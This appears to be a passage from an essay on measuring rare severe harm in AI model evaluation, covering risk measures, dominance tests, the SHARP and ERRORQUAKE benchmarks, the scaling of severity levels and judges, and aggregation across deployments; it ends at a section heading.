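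Translation invariance is the hardest axiom to justify outside finance. It lets a bank treat its risk measure as an amount of capital, because adding cash to a portfolio lowers the measure by the same amount. An AI developer has no stock of negative harm to set aside. The axiom still applies to a small sure harm, such as a minute that every user loses to a needless warning, but few release decisions will depend on that. An evaluator who wants the property has little choice of curve for transforming losses. *Entropy coherent and entropy convex measures of risk* shows that requiring it narrows a broad class of measures based on expected transformed losses to the entropic (exponential) kind.

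The mean is therefore the only coherent certainty equivalent, because the exponential form, the only other one with translation invariance, isn't homogeneous. Lack of coherence is a weak objection to the others, since the worst case satisfies all four axioms and is a poor guide to most decisions. Convex risk measures, which include the exponential CE, weaken the axioms by replacing subadditivity and homogeneity with the requirement that a blend of two risks should score no worse than the same blend of their scores. For AI, that roughly means that sending half of the traffic to each of two models shouldn't score worse than the average of their scores when each is used alone. *Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) covers both classes.

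### When every convex curve gives the same verdict

Sometimes evaluators can rank two models without choosing a curve or a cut-off. One model first-order dominates another if, for every level of harm, it is no more likely to exceed that level. Anyone who prefers less harm to more will then agree on the ranking. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely than B to cause harm above 0.5 (1% against 0.01%), but only B can cause harm above 50.

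Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. For harms, one model dominates another in this sense if its tail average is no higher than the other's for every worst fraction of runs, up to and including all of them. Equivalently, every evaluator whose disutility is rising and convex in harm judges the first model at least as good as the second. Model A dominates B because their tail averages are equal for fractions of 1% or more and A's is lower for all smaller fractions. This is equivalent to B being a mean-preserving spread of A.

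Dominance soon fails if the means differ in the other direction. Suppose model A failed in 2% of runs instead of 1%. Its mean harm would be 0.02, twice B's, while its worst 0.1% would still average 1 against B's 10. Neither model dominates, and the verdict depends on how much extra weight the evaluator gives to severe failures:

| Measure | The 2% version of A is worse if | B is worse if |
|---|---|---|
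| Failures of harm 1 as bad as one of harm 100 | fewer than 200 | more than 200 |
| Power CE | *γ* is below 1.15 | *γ* is above 1.15 |
| Exponential CE | *θ* is below about 0.0127 | *θ* is above about 0.0127 |
| Tail average | the fraction is above 1% | the fraction is below 1% |

The earlier evaluator, who would accept 300 small failures to prevent one large one, would still choose A. Checking for dominance first shows whether an argument about curvature is needed.

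### Dominance tests of language models

In an early application to language models, IBM researchers Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) argued in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that rankings should account for rare bad outputs as well as typical ones. They ranked 12 models on instruction following, using 5,000 test items and eight automatic metrics, and five models on the toxicity of their text.

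Exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample, because a single crossing of the two models' curves breaks it. Nitsure and colleagues therefore calculated a violation ratio. They summed the squared gap between the curves over all fractions of runs, then measured what share of the total came from fractions where the model being tested for dominance had the worse curve. A ratio of 0 means that this model dominates completely, and a ratio of 1 means that the other one does. They averaged each model's ratio over its comparisons with all the others, and repeatedly resampled the data to test whether the averages differed by more than chance would produce.

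The clearest result is that Flan-T5 came sixth out of 12 models on mean win rate but close to last under the other methods, because its worst outputs were so poor. Mean win rate is a common leaderboard score that counts how often a model beats its rivals. The invented models show how this happens. Over paired runs, model B beats model A about 1% of the time and loses 0.01% of the time, so it wins about a hundred times as often as it loses.

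The toxicity results are weaker evidence for tail measures. Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the completions. First-order and second-order tests ranked the five models the same way on the combined set of toxic and harmless prompts, and MPT 30B was the least toxic in every version.

A more serious limitation for rare severe harm is that Nitsure and colleagues combined their metrics by replacing each score with its percentile among the outputs of all the models. Percentiles show which of two outputs is worse but not by how much, so an output a thousand times as harmful as the next worst sits only one place below it. Applied to harm from models A and B, this method would score B's failures barely lower than A's, and would rank B as safer because it has a hundredth as many failures. The dominance test itself would work on amounts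 of harm, if evaluators had them.

Similar tests already existed for comparing neural networks whose results vary between training runs. *deep-significance* (2022) packaged one based on first-order dominance, relaxed to allow some violation. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extended dominance tests to several metrics at once, so evaluators don't have to merge the metrics into a single score and lose information about how they vary together. *SHARP* (2026) ranked 11 models by tail risk on 901 prompts.

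Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) moved the idea from testing to training in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Earlier safety training had capped a model's average harm score. They instead required the scores to improve on a reference model's across the quantiles, and reported less harmful answers than the earlier method, with comparable helpfulness. However, their constraint adds up the improvements at quantiles where the trained model is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. As they acknowledge, meeting it doesn't prove dominance. In principle, a model could meet it through large gains on ordinary answers while its worst answers got worse, unless the trainer puts most of the weight on the upper quantiles.

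These methods are not yet routine. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) compares whole distributions of model responses but leaves tail-risk analysis to future work.

### Bending harm or reweighting probabilities

A certainty equivalent applies a nonlinear function to the amounts of harm and keeps their probabilities unchanged. The tail average instead changes the weights of the runs. It multiplies the weight of the worst runs by 1/*α*, gives the rest no weight, and averages the amounts of harm without transforming them.

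Spectral risk measures generalise the tail average. The evaluator sorts the runs by harm and gives each a weight that depends on its rank. The weights must average 1 and never fall as harm rises. Equal weights give the mean. One smoother choice gives the expected harm of the worst run in a batch of *k*. With *k* at 100, this score is 0.63 for model A and 1.00 for model B. Because the weights rise steadily instead of jumping at a cut-off, the evaluator can tell the two models apart without guessing their failure rates.

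The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both kinds of adjustment. Outcomes have utilities as usual, and a separate function *r* transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If a model's failures are all the same size and occur with probability *p*, failure gets a weight of 1 − *r*(1 − *p*) instead of *p*. Setting *r*(*x*) = *x*² only about doubles small probabilities. With harm unadjusted, models A and B then score almost the same, 0.0199 and 0.0200. Setting *r*(*x*) = *x*¹⁰⁰ gives the batch measure again.

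Reweighting may appeal to evaluators who accept the moral case for the mean, because it lets them hold that a lost day is equally bad however many other people lose one, and still be cautious about unlikely bad outcomes. But in practice they will accept more expected lost days to avoid many being lost at once, so a person who loses a day as a result has much the same complaint.

The practical drawback is that a run's weight depends on the other runs in the test. For example, when we average over the worst 0.5% of runs, the version of model A that fails in 2% of runs scores 1 and model B scores 2. If we then add three harmless runs to both tests for every original one, A's failure rate falls to 0.5%. Its failures still make up the whole of the worst 0.5%, so its score stays at 1, but B's score falls to 0.5. B has gone from scoring worse than A to scoring better, although neither model has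 changed and both tests were padded in the same way.

This reversal cannot happen with a certainty equivalent. The padding divides each model's expected disutility by four (counting a harmless run as zero), so the models stay in the same order. More generally, mixing the same extra runs into both tests never changes which model has the higher CE. Since the number of easy tasks in an AI test is often fairly arbitrary, this seems a strong reason to prefer a CE for comparing models.

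### One family that contains both

The tail average and the exponential CE are nevertheless special cases of a single formula. Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, call it the optimized certainty equivalent, and had first proposed it in 1986. In Holland and Tanabe's version for losses, it is

OCE = the minimum over *c* of { *c* + E[*φ*(*h* − *c*)] }.

The evaluator counts some amount of harm, *c*, as if it were sure to occur, and applies a penalty function *φ* only to the actual harm minus *c*. The function is convex, never decreases, and has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if it has a kink there, left and right slopes with 1 between them). The evaluator then picks the *c* that makes the total smallest.

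| Penalty *φ*(*x*) | Best *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | any | Mean harm |
| *x*/*α* if *x* is positive, otherwise 0 | the quantile | Tail average over the worst *α* |
| (exp(*θx*) − 1)/*θ* | the exponential CE | Exponential CE |

The tail average over the worst 0.1% of runs is 1 for model A and 10 for model B. For model A, setting *c* to 0 gives a total of 0.01/0.001 = 10, but setting *c* to 1 leaves no excess to penalise and gives the lowest total, 1. For model B, *c* = 0 gives the lowest total.

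For the exponential penalty, the slope of the total with respect to *c* is 1 − E[exp(*θ*(*h* − *c*))]. The total is smallest where this slope is zero, so the best *c* satisfies exp(*θc*) = E[exp(*θh*)], which is the definition of the exponential CE. The expected penalty at that point is zero, so the OCE equals this *c*. For model B with *θ* = 0.1, the total is 22.0 at *c* = 0, 11.64 at *c* = 11.64 and 14.3 at *c* = 20.

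The formula also explains why adding harmless runs to the test can change the ranking under the tail-average penalty but not under the exponential penalty. The added runs move *c* in both cases. Under the exponential penalty, this multiplies every run's exp(*θh*) by the same factor, so the ranking depends only on the average of those exponentials. Under the tail-average penalty, it changes which runs count.

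Power certainty equivalents with *γ* above 1 don't belong to the family, because every OCE is translation invariant and they are not.

Within the family, the slope of *φ* determines how much an extra unit of harm can matter. In the tail average over the worst 0.1%, an extra unit counts for at most 1,000 times what it adds to the mean. The exponential CE has no such limit. With *θ* at 0.1, a small increase in the harm of model B's failures counts for about 6,900 times what it adds to the mean. If the failures were rarer still, this multiple would grow with their size. An evaluator who wants to give severe failures extra weight, up to a limit, can choose a penalty whose slope rises with harm and then levels off.

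## What do severity-scored tests of language models show, and can their scales support the calculation?

Every measure so far requires amounts of harm as inputs, but tests of language models seldom produce them. They usually produce severity scores, which are grades that a human rater or another language model gives to each answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure the severe tail of the score distribution as well as the average. According to both, models with similar averages can have very different tails.

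### SHARP and the worst 5% of answers

The 901 prompts that *SHARP* put to its 11 models test for social harm. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded every answer without knowing which model wrote it. The grades become a single number in four steps:

1. Grades from 1 to 10 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined into four scores, for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether the claims are sound).
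2. A pooling formula merges the three judges' scores, leaning towards the most severe.
3. The four scores *s* give a combined harm score, *H* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄). If the scores were independent probabilities, this would be the chance of at least one kind of harm.
4. A logarithm turns *H* into "log-risk", −ln(1 − *H*).

The main statistic is the tail average of log-risk over the worst 5% of answers, which is about 45 answers per model.

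| Model | Mean harm score | Mean log-risk | Tail average of log-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.212 | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.202 | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.232 | 0.560 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.252 | 0.589 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.748 | 4.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.405 | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.434 | 1.296 | 5.73 |
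| Mistral Large | 0.413 | 1.322 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.554 | 1.968 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.612 | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly higher mean log-risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78). Of the 55 pairs of models, this is the only one whose order changes between the two measures. The two models' 95% intervals overlap on both measures, so the reversal may be due to chance.

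The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Wherever one model's tail average is more than twice another's, its mean log-risk is at least 2.8 times as high. Among pairs whose means are within 10% of each other, tail averages differ by at most 13%. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both mean and tail, although an appendix presents them as a "decision flip" between the two.

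The agreement is close partly because harm in this test was not rare. The worst 5% of answers account for only about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's total log-risk, and for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. By contrast, all the harm from models A and B comes from at most 1% of their runs. The prompts in *SHARP* seem to have provoked frequent moderate failures, so its results are weak evidence on whether averages conceal rare severe ones.

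*SHARP* also proposes choosing models by setting a tolerance, excluding every model whose tail average exceeds it, and treating models that the test can't separate as a single tier. With a tolerance of 4, for example, the first five models in the table pass, and the same five would pass under a cap of 0.6 on mean log-risk. For these 11 models, some cap on the mean would select the same set as the tail rule unless the tolerance lies between 3.50 and 3.78. The tail rule could matter more for models whose failures are rarer, but someone would first have to specify how much damage a log-risk of 4 represents.

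### Two curves inside SHARP

The formula that pools the judges' scores, called log-sum-exp, is *τ* (tau) times the logarithm of the average of exp(score/*τ*), with *τ* set to 0.20. This is an exponential certainty equivalent with *θ* = 1/*τ* = 5, taken over three equally weighted judges rather than over runs. If two judges score an answer 0.2 and the third scores it 0.8, the plain average is 0.40 and the pooled score is 0.60.

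This kind of pooling adds caution when judges disagree about a single answer. It gives no extra weight to answers that all three judges consider severe, since three scores of 0.8 pool to exactly 0.8. The ranking of models stayed the same when *τ* was 0.15 or 0.25, but this is a weak test because both settings pull the pooled score towards the harshest judge's, and the judges' scores were usually close together, with an average deviation of 0.04 to 0.06.

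The logarithm in the fourth step affects the results more. It applies a convex disutility function to the harm score. An answer with *H* at 0.90 has a log-risk of 2.3 and an answer with *H* at 0.99 has 4.6, so raising *H* from 0.90 to 0.99 adds as much log-risk as raising it from 0 to 0.90. Mean log-risk is therefore an expected disutility, which makes it already risk-sensitive even though its column looks like a plain average.

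This is enough to reverse a ranking. DeepSeek Chat has a higher mean harm score than Mistral Large (0.434 against 0.413) but a lower mean log-risk (1.296 against 1.322). Converting the log-risks back into harm scores gives certainty equivalents of 0.726 for DeepSeek Chat and 0.733 for Mistral Large, so Mistral Large looks worse even without a tail average.

A small constant also affects the tail. If a model's pooled score reached 1 in any dimension, the logarithm would be infinite, so *SHARP* adds one millionth before taking it. This caps the dimension's contribution at about 13.8. Nothing about social harm makes one millionth a better choice than one thousandth, which would lower the cap to 6.9. A single answer at the 13.8 cap would add 0.31 to a tail average over 45 answers, which is more than the gap of 0.28 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

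*SHARP* describes its scores as only "ordinally meaningful", so a higher score is worse, but the size of the gap between two scores has no definite meaning. This undercuts means and tail averages of the scores, because both depend on the size of those gaps.

### ERRORQUAKE and the slope of the tail

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks for the same pattern in factual errors. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Judge models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in half-point steps.

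Wang summarises each model's errors with a slope, *b*, which seismologists use for earthquakes. If *N* is the number of errors at or above severity *m*, then log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*. When *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A lower *b* means severe errors make up a larger share of the errors within the severity range where the line was fitted.

Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 have error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% intervals don't overlap. With model judges alone, the count is 31.

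The higher figure is hard to accept. Three experts rated 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 per model. Fifteen models make only 105 pairs, so these ratings can't yield a count out of 210. Wang also refers to "human-consensus" scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix cited for them contains only results from model judges. The figure of 31 has visible support, but it ranges from 7 to 58 depending on how the two judges' scores are combined.

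The slopes are not always comparable, because the fitting procedure sets a separate starting point on the severity scale for each model. With a common starting point, the number of separable pairs is 22 at severity 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but only 2 at 3.0.

In the preprint's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both have an error rate of about 58.6%. DeepSeek's lower slope (0.655 against 1.122) suggests that it has the more dangerous tail, but the two models' rates of severe errors aren't consistent with that.

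| Errors per million questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 2.0 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| Severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Severity 3.0 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek's errors are no more common than Ministral's at any of these levels except 3.0, where they are more common by one in a million. In the preprint's table of fitted slopes, DeepSeek's line starts at severity 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale.

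A simpler comparison better supports the basic idea. Wang directly compared the rates of errors at severity 3 or more, and 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed by more than chance would explain. Wang claims differences of an order of magnitude, but in the preprint's table the largest ratio at that severity between two models with similar error rates is about 3.5. That difference could still matter to someone choosing between them.

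Several checks failed, and to Wang's credit the preprint lists them:

- **Coarser scales.** Merging the nine severity levels into seven reduced the correlation with the original ranking of slopes to 0.43, and merging them into five reduced it to 0.16. The pass mark was 0.85.
- **Predicting severe errors.** Slopes fitted to errors on easy questions were supposed to predict how many severe errors a model would make on hard ones. The rank correlation was 0.44 against a target of 0.75. The predicted number was within a factor of 1.5 of the truth for only four models, and it was too low for 17 of the 21.
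- **Choice of cutoff.** Larger models appear to have heavier tails under the default method, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. If every line starts at severity 1.5, the correlation becomes +0.84.

The failed prediction is the most discouraging of these for evaluators, who would like to learn about severe failures from the mild ones they see more often. In this test, evaluators relying on mild failures on easy questions would have expected too few severe failures on hard ones.

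The scale's levels track how wrong an answer is and whether the model invented it. A score of 2 might be a wrong year for a major event, a score of 3 a wrong law cited in answer to a legal question, and a score of 4 a non-existent book. Even a perfect record of these scores would be a poor guide to damage, because an invented novel may harm nobody, while a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose could kill a patient.

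### When a severity level is not an amount of harm

A certainty equivalent requires amounts of harm with meaningful ratios, which severity levels rarely provide. Suppose a rater uses levels 0 to 3, and each level above 1 represents ten times the harm of the level below. If level 1 counts as 1 unit of harm, level 2 counts as 10 and level 3 as 100.

Model A fails at level 1 in 1% of runs, so its average level is 0.01. Model B fails at level 3 in 0.01% of runs, so its average level is 0.0003. B looks more than thirty times better than A, although their mean harm is the same.

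The scale acts as a disutility function. If a level is a rising function *g* of harm *h*, averaging levels means calculating E[*g*(*h*)]. Here *g* maps harms of 1, 10 and 100 to 1, 2 and 3, so it is concave. An evaluator who averages these levels treats three failures of harm 1 as equally bad as one failure of harm 100, probably without noticing.

Adding a convex curve afterwards may not be enough to undo this, as the table shows for five quantities an evaluator might average.

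| Quantity averaged | Failures of harm 1 as bad as one of harm 100 | Model A | Model B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | A is worse |
| Level squared | 9 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | A is worse |
| exp(level) − 1 | 11 | 0.017 | 0.0019 | A is worse |
| Harm | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Level |
| Level to the power 5.19 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.03 | B is worse |

Even squaring the levels gives severe failures less weight than the plain mean of harm does. The evaluator who would accept 300 small failures to prevent one large one needs an exponent of about 5.19 on these levels but only 1.24 on harm. Readers therefore need the scale to interpret an exponent, just as they need the unit to interpret *θ*.

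More generally, suppose each step up the scale multiplies harm by *r*, and the evaluator converts levels to harm and raises harm to the power *γ*. A level-3 failure then counts *r*^(2*γ*) times as much as a level-1 failure. This weight is about 300 if *r* is 10 and *γ* is 1.24, and also if *r* is 17.3 and *γ* is 1. An evaluator who is especially averse to severe failures can therefore get the same answer as one who has no special aversion but thinks severe failures do more harm. The test results can't show which view an evaluator holds, and if these two disagree with a third evaluator, they may not know whether the dispute is about facts or values.

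*SHARP* uses a logarithm that is convex in the harm score, but that score comes from grades spaced evenly from 1 to 10. If the damage behind those grades rises roughly tenfold every few points, the even spacing makes the score strongly concave in damage, and the combined curve could be convex or concave. So we can't tell whether *SHARP* gives severe harms more than proportional weight, although it is designed to.

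The measures require different properties of a severity scale. A quantile or a test of first-order dominance uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering the levels in the same order can't change the ranking. The mean and the tail average also require equal steps on the scale to represent equal differences in severity. Certainty equivalents require this too, and the exponential form also depends on the scale's unit, while the power form depends on its zero point.

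### Common scoring rules and what they imply

Many safety tests do arithmetic on severity levels without defining how much harm each level represents. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, grades the harm behind each request from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are minor and reversible, levels 4 to 6 irreversible but not lethal, and levels 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic. The benchmark compares models by their average harm severity, so one lethal outcome at level 7 counts for less than three reversible outcomes at level 3.

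*SciHazard* (2026), which tests whether models give dangerous scientific help, instead multiplies the question's hazard level, from 1 to 5, by a factor between ¼ and 1 for how usable and how new the information in the answer is. Refusals score zero. A full answer to a question at the highest hazard level therefore counts five times as much as one at the lowest. That ratio is far too small if the highest level includes anything like a mass-casualty weapon.

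AI developers average such scores too. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's in 2025, it plotted the average score that a Claude-based judge gave each model across all observed interactions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again compared models by their scores on an automated behavioural audit. Averages like these can show whether a model's typical conduct is improving, but they are a weak basis for claims about rare severe conduct, because the maximum score on a short scale limits how much any one interaction can move the average.

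*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests medical advice on 100 real consultation cases and 1,000 variants of them. Specialist physicians rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. The benchmark explicitly weights mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24, so a reader who would give severe errors more weight can see where they disagree. However, the team chose the ratio by searching for weights that kept the ranking of models stable, and a stable ranking is not evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one.

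The benchmark also measures the share of cases with potential for severe harm, which doesn't depend on the weights. This share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, so a harm scale that covered only harmful actions would have missed them.

### Judges who agree on the order

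Benchmark papers usually support their scores by showing that judges agree. Judges agree most easily on which failures are worse, but a certainty equivalent needs agreement on how much worse they are.

*CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of physical hazards for robots and other embodied agents, used two language models to grade hazards from 1 to 10. Their rankings correlated at 0.94. People who compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity bands agreed with the ordering 93% of the time. Both checks test only the order of the hazards, so the results would be the same whether the top hazards were ten times or a million times as harmful as the bottom ones.

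Work on essay marking shows that rank correlations can miss large scoring errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model judges with human markers on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One judge marked 30 points higher than the humans on average and another 189 points lower, but rank statistics did not reveal these differences. The judges also compressed the scale, giving the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points too many and the strongest fifth 216 too few. Harm may not behave like essay quality, but a judge that compressed severity in the same way would underrate the worst failures and overrate trivial ones, which would have the same effect as a concave disutility function.

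A scale can also have redundant levels. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used Rasch analysis, a statistical method that estimates how severe an item must be before a rater moves from one level to the next. On several scales these thresholds were out of order, so some middle levels were never the most likely rating for any item. This happened even where models agreed closely, as on a question about violence where agreement was 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement).

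*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a related model that corrects for strict and lenient judges and doesn't assume that levels are evenly spaced. It warns that assuming even spacing can put models in the wrong order, and that collecting more data will not fix this. The correction is worth making, but the model's output is in log-odds, which describe how raters respond, so a step of one unit is still not a fixed amount of damage.

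Random errors by judges can cancel out in an average of severity levels, but they no longer do so once an evaluator converts the levels to harm. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested combinations of prompts, scales and models against human ratings. For toxicity on a scale of 1 to 7, 97% of the designs were off by more than half a point on a typical answer, although only 20% were biased by more than 0.2 points on average. If each level represents ten times the harm of the level below, and a judge is equally likely to score half a level too high or half a level too low, the estimated harm is either 3.16 or 0.32 times the true harm, and averages 1.74 times it. A certainty equivalent calculated from squared harm would be 2.25 times its correct value. A model would therefore look more dangerous simply because its answers were harder to grade.

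Model judges can also be biased at the severe end, where there are few examples to check. In Wang's pilot study of 100 answers, a human rater confirmed only 22% of the judges' scores of 3 or more. Even the human experts were only moderately consistent individually, with a reliability of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was lower for the model judges, at 0.37 for one and 0.55 for the average of two.

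*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes that anyone who aggregates judges' scores should report the direction of the judges' bias, how widely their scores spread compared with human scores, and how often the scores cross a given threshold. The rate of threshold crossing is probably the most useful of these for severe failures, because one answer wrongly placed in the top level can affect the aggregate more than hundreds of correct grades at lower levels.

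### Anchoring the levels in outcomes

The remedy is to define levels by what happens to people, then give each level an amount of harm. Medicine has a partial model. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded bad advice on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. The definition of severe harm refers to life-saving treatment, shortened life expectancy or major lasting injury. Two clinicians who disagree about such a level can argue about the likely outcome for the patient. (The study settled disagreements by taking the more severe grade, which is again a hidden form of caution.)

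Outcomes still need a common unit. Money works well for financial losses, since a failure that costs £100,000 does a hundred times the financial damage of one that costs £1,000. Deaths and injuries can be counted within each kind, with ten broken arms being ten times one broken arm. Comparing kinds of harm requires an exchange rate, such as how many broken arms equal one death, and choosing that rate is a value judgement.

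It helps to choose the exchange rate separately from the curvature. An exchange rate compares what one person suffers with what another person suffers, while curvature concerns whether the same injuries are worse when they come from a single failure. Raters can confuse the two if they are simply asked how bad a failure is. Someone who answers that a disaster with 100 deaths is 300 times as bad as a single death has already applied a convex curve. An evaluator who enters 300 as the amount of harm and then applies another curve will count the aversion twice. It is safer to ask how many people would suffer which outcomes, so that the number of deaths is entered as 100 and any extra weight comes from *D*.

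Raters must also score the size of a harm separately from its probability. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge model assess health and financial advice using both the likelihood and the severity of harm, then give one overall safety score. That suits a summary for users, but it removes the spread of outcomes that a certainty equivalent is meant to evaluate. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. If a rater records only the expected harm, 10, an evaluator who squares harm to get disutility will calculate 100. The correct expected disutility is 10% of 10,000, or 1,000.

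Part of that uncertainty is about who receives the answer. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same responses scored about 5 out of 7 for safety when the judge knew nothing about the user, and about 3 when it knew the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, isolation or chronic illness. A score for a typical user can therefore hide the cases where the advice does the most damage. To estimate the harm distribution, raters would have to grade each answer for several kinds of user and weight the results by how common those users are.

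All this is expensive, and for some failures, such as a cyberattack that somebody stopped early, raters have to guess the outcome. They may be able to say only that the damage would have been closer to a million pounds than to a thousand. Levels spaced by factors of ten are a reasonable way to record such guesses, as long as the evaluator converts the levels back into amounts of harm before averaging.

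If even the spacing between levels is unknown, evaluators can report the share of runs at or above each level and work out which spacings would change the ranking. For models A and B, with failures at levels 1 and 3, B has the higher mean harm if each step multiplies harm by more than 10, and the higher mean squared harm if each step multiplies harm by more than about 3.2. An evaluator who is sure that each step multiplies harm by at least 5, but unsure whether the factor reaches 10, can therefore rank the models by mean squared harm but not by mean harm.

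## Should the curve be applied to one run, one incident or the whole deployment?

Evaluators must decide how much harm to add together before they apply the disutility curve. The certainty equivalents so far have mostly described a single run, but a developer who expects a million runs could add up the harm from all of them and apply the curve to the total. This choice can remove nearly all the extra weight on severe failures, or increase it enormously.

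### How independent harms average out

Suppose first that runs are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The means and variances of independent harms both add up. If one run has mean harm *m* and variance *σ*², the total over *N* runs has mean *Nm* and variance *Nσ*². The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so with *γ* at 2

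CE of total harm = √((*Nm*)² + *Nσ*²).

The first term grows with the square of *N* and the second only with *N*, so in a large deployment the mean dominates.

| Runs | Mean total harm | CE, model A | CE, model B | B's CE divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.5 | 141 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000.5 | 10,050 | 1.005 |

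A tenfold gap for one run has become half a percent, because over a million runs both totals usually stay close to 10,000.

The speed of the change depends on the expected number of failures. With *k* expected failures of equal size, the CE is about √(1 + 1/*k*) times the mean. Model B's CE is 41% above its mean with one expected failure and 0.5% above it with a hundred.

Adding up harm across runs before applying the curve can also reverse a ranking. The version of model A that fails in 2% of runs has twice B's mean harm. Its CE for one run is 0.14 against B's 1, so an evaluator who squares the harm of single runs would choose A. If the same evaluator squares the total harm over a million runs instead, A's CE is 20,000.5 against B's 10,050, and the evaluator would choose B.

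### Why the exponential form does not average out

Under exponential disutility, the CE of the total of several independent harms equals the sum of their separate CEs. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof. For harms *X* and *Y*, exp(*θ*(*X* + *Y*)) equals exp(*θX*) × exp(*θY*). If *X* and *Y* are independent, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

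B's penalty per run therefore stays the same however many runs there are. With *θ* at 0.1, a million runs have a CE of 11.64 million, although their total harm will almost certainly be between 5,000 and 15,000. Hardly anyone would accept a sure harm of 11.64 million to avoid that. The CE is so high because a *θ* of 0.1 means a risk tolerance of 10 units, which is far too low for totals in the thousands.

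With a risk tolerance of 10,000 instead, the CEs of the two totals are 10,000.5 and 10,050, the same as with squared harm. They match because both curves have an Arrow-Pratt measure of 1/10,000 at the mean total. For squared harm, the measure is 1 divided by the mean, so it falls from 100 for one run to 1/10,000 for a million runs. For an exponential curve, it stays the same until the evaluator changes *θ*.

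Additivity has a practical use when different teams make separate decisions. Suppose two teams at one developer each minimise the CE of their own harm, with *γ* at 2:

- The first team must choose between a sure harm of 7 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. The toss has a CE of 7.07, so the team takes the sure harm.
- The second team must choose between a sure harm of 106 and a coin toss between 100 and 110. The toss has a CE of 105.1, so the team takes the toss.

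Together they cause harm of 107 or 117 with equal probability. If both had chosen the other option, the total would have been 106 or 116. Mu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, teams facing independent risks can rule out such mistakes only if they all use the same measure, and that measure is additive and never rewards more harm. The only such measures are exponential CEs and weighted averages of them, including the mean, the best case and the worst case as limits. If the harms may depend on each other, only the mean is additive.

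Very heavy tails narrow the choice further. If larger harms don't become rare fast enough, E[exp(*θh*)] is infinite and so is the exponential CE. In *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, Whitmeyer (2026) asks which additive measures stay finite and never fall when harm becomes more spread out. If the measure must cover harms with infinite variance, only the mean qualifies. If every variance is finite, the evaluator can also add a multiple of the variance to the mean, but this can give a less harmful model a worse score, as can adding the standard deviation. An evaluator could keep the exponential CE finite by capping harm, but the result may then depend mainly on the cap.

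### Samuelson's argument about repeated bets

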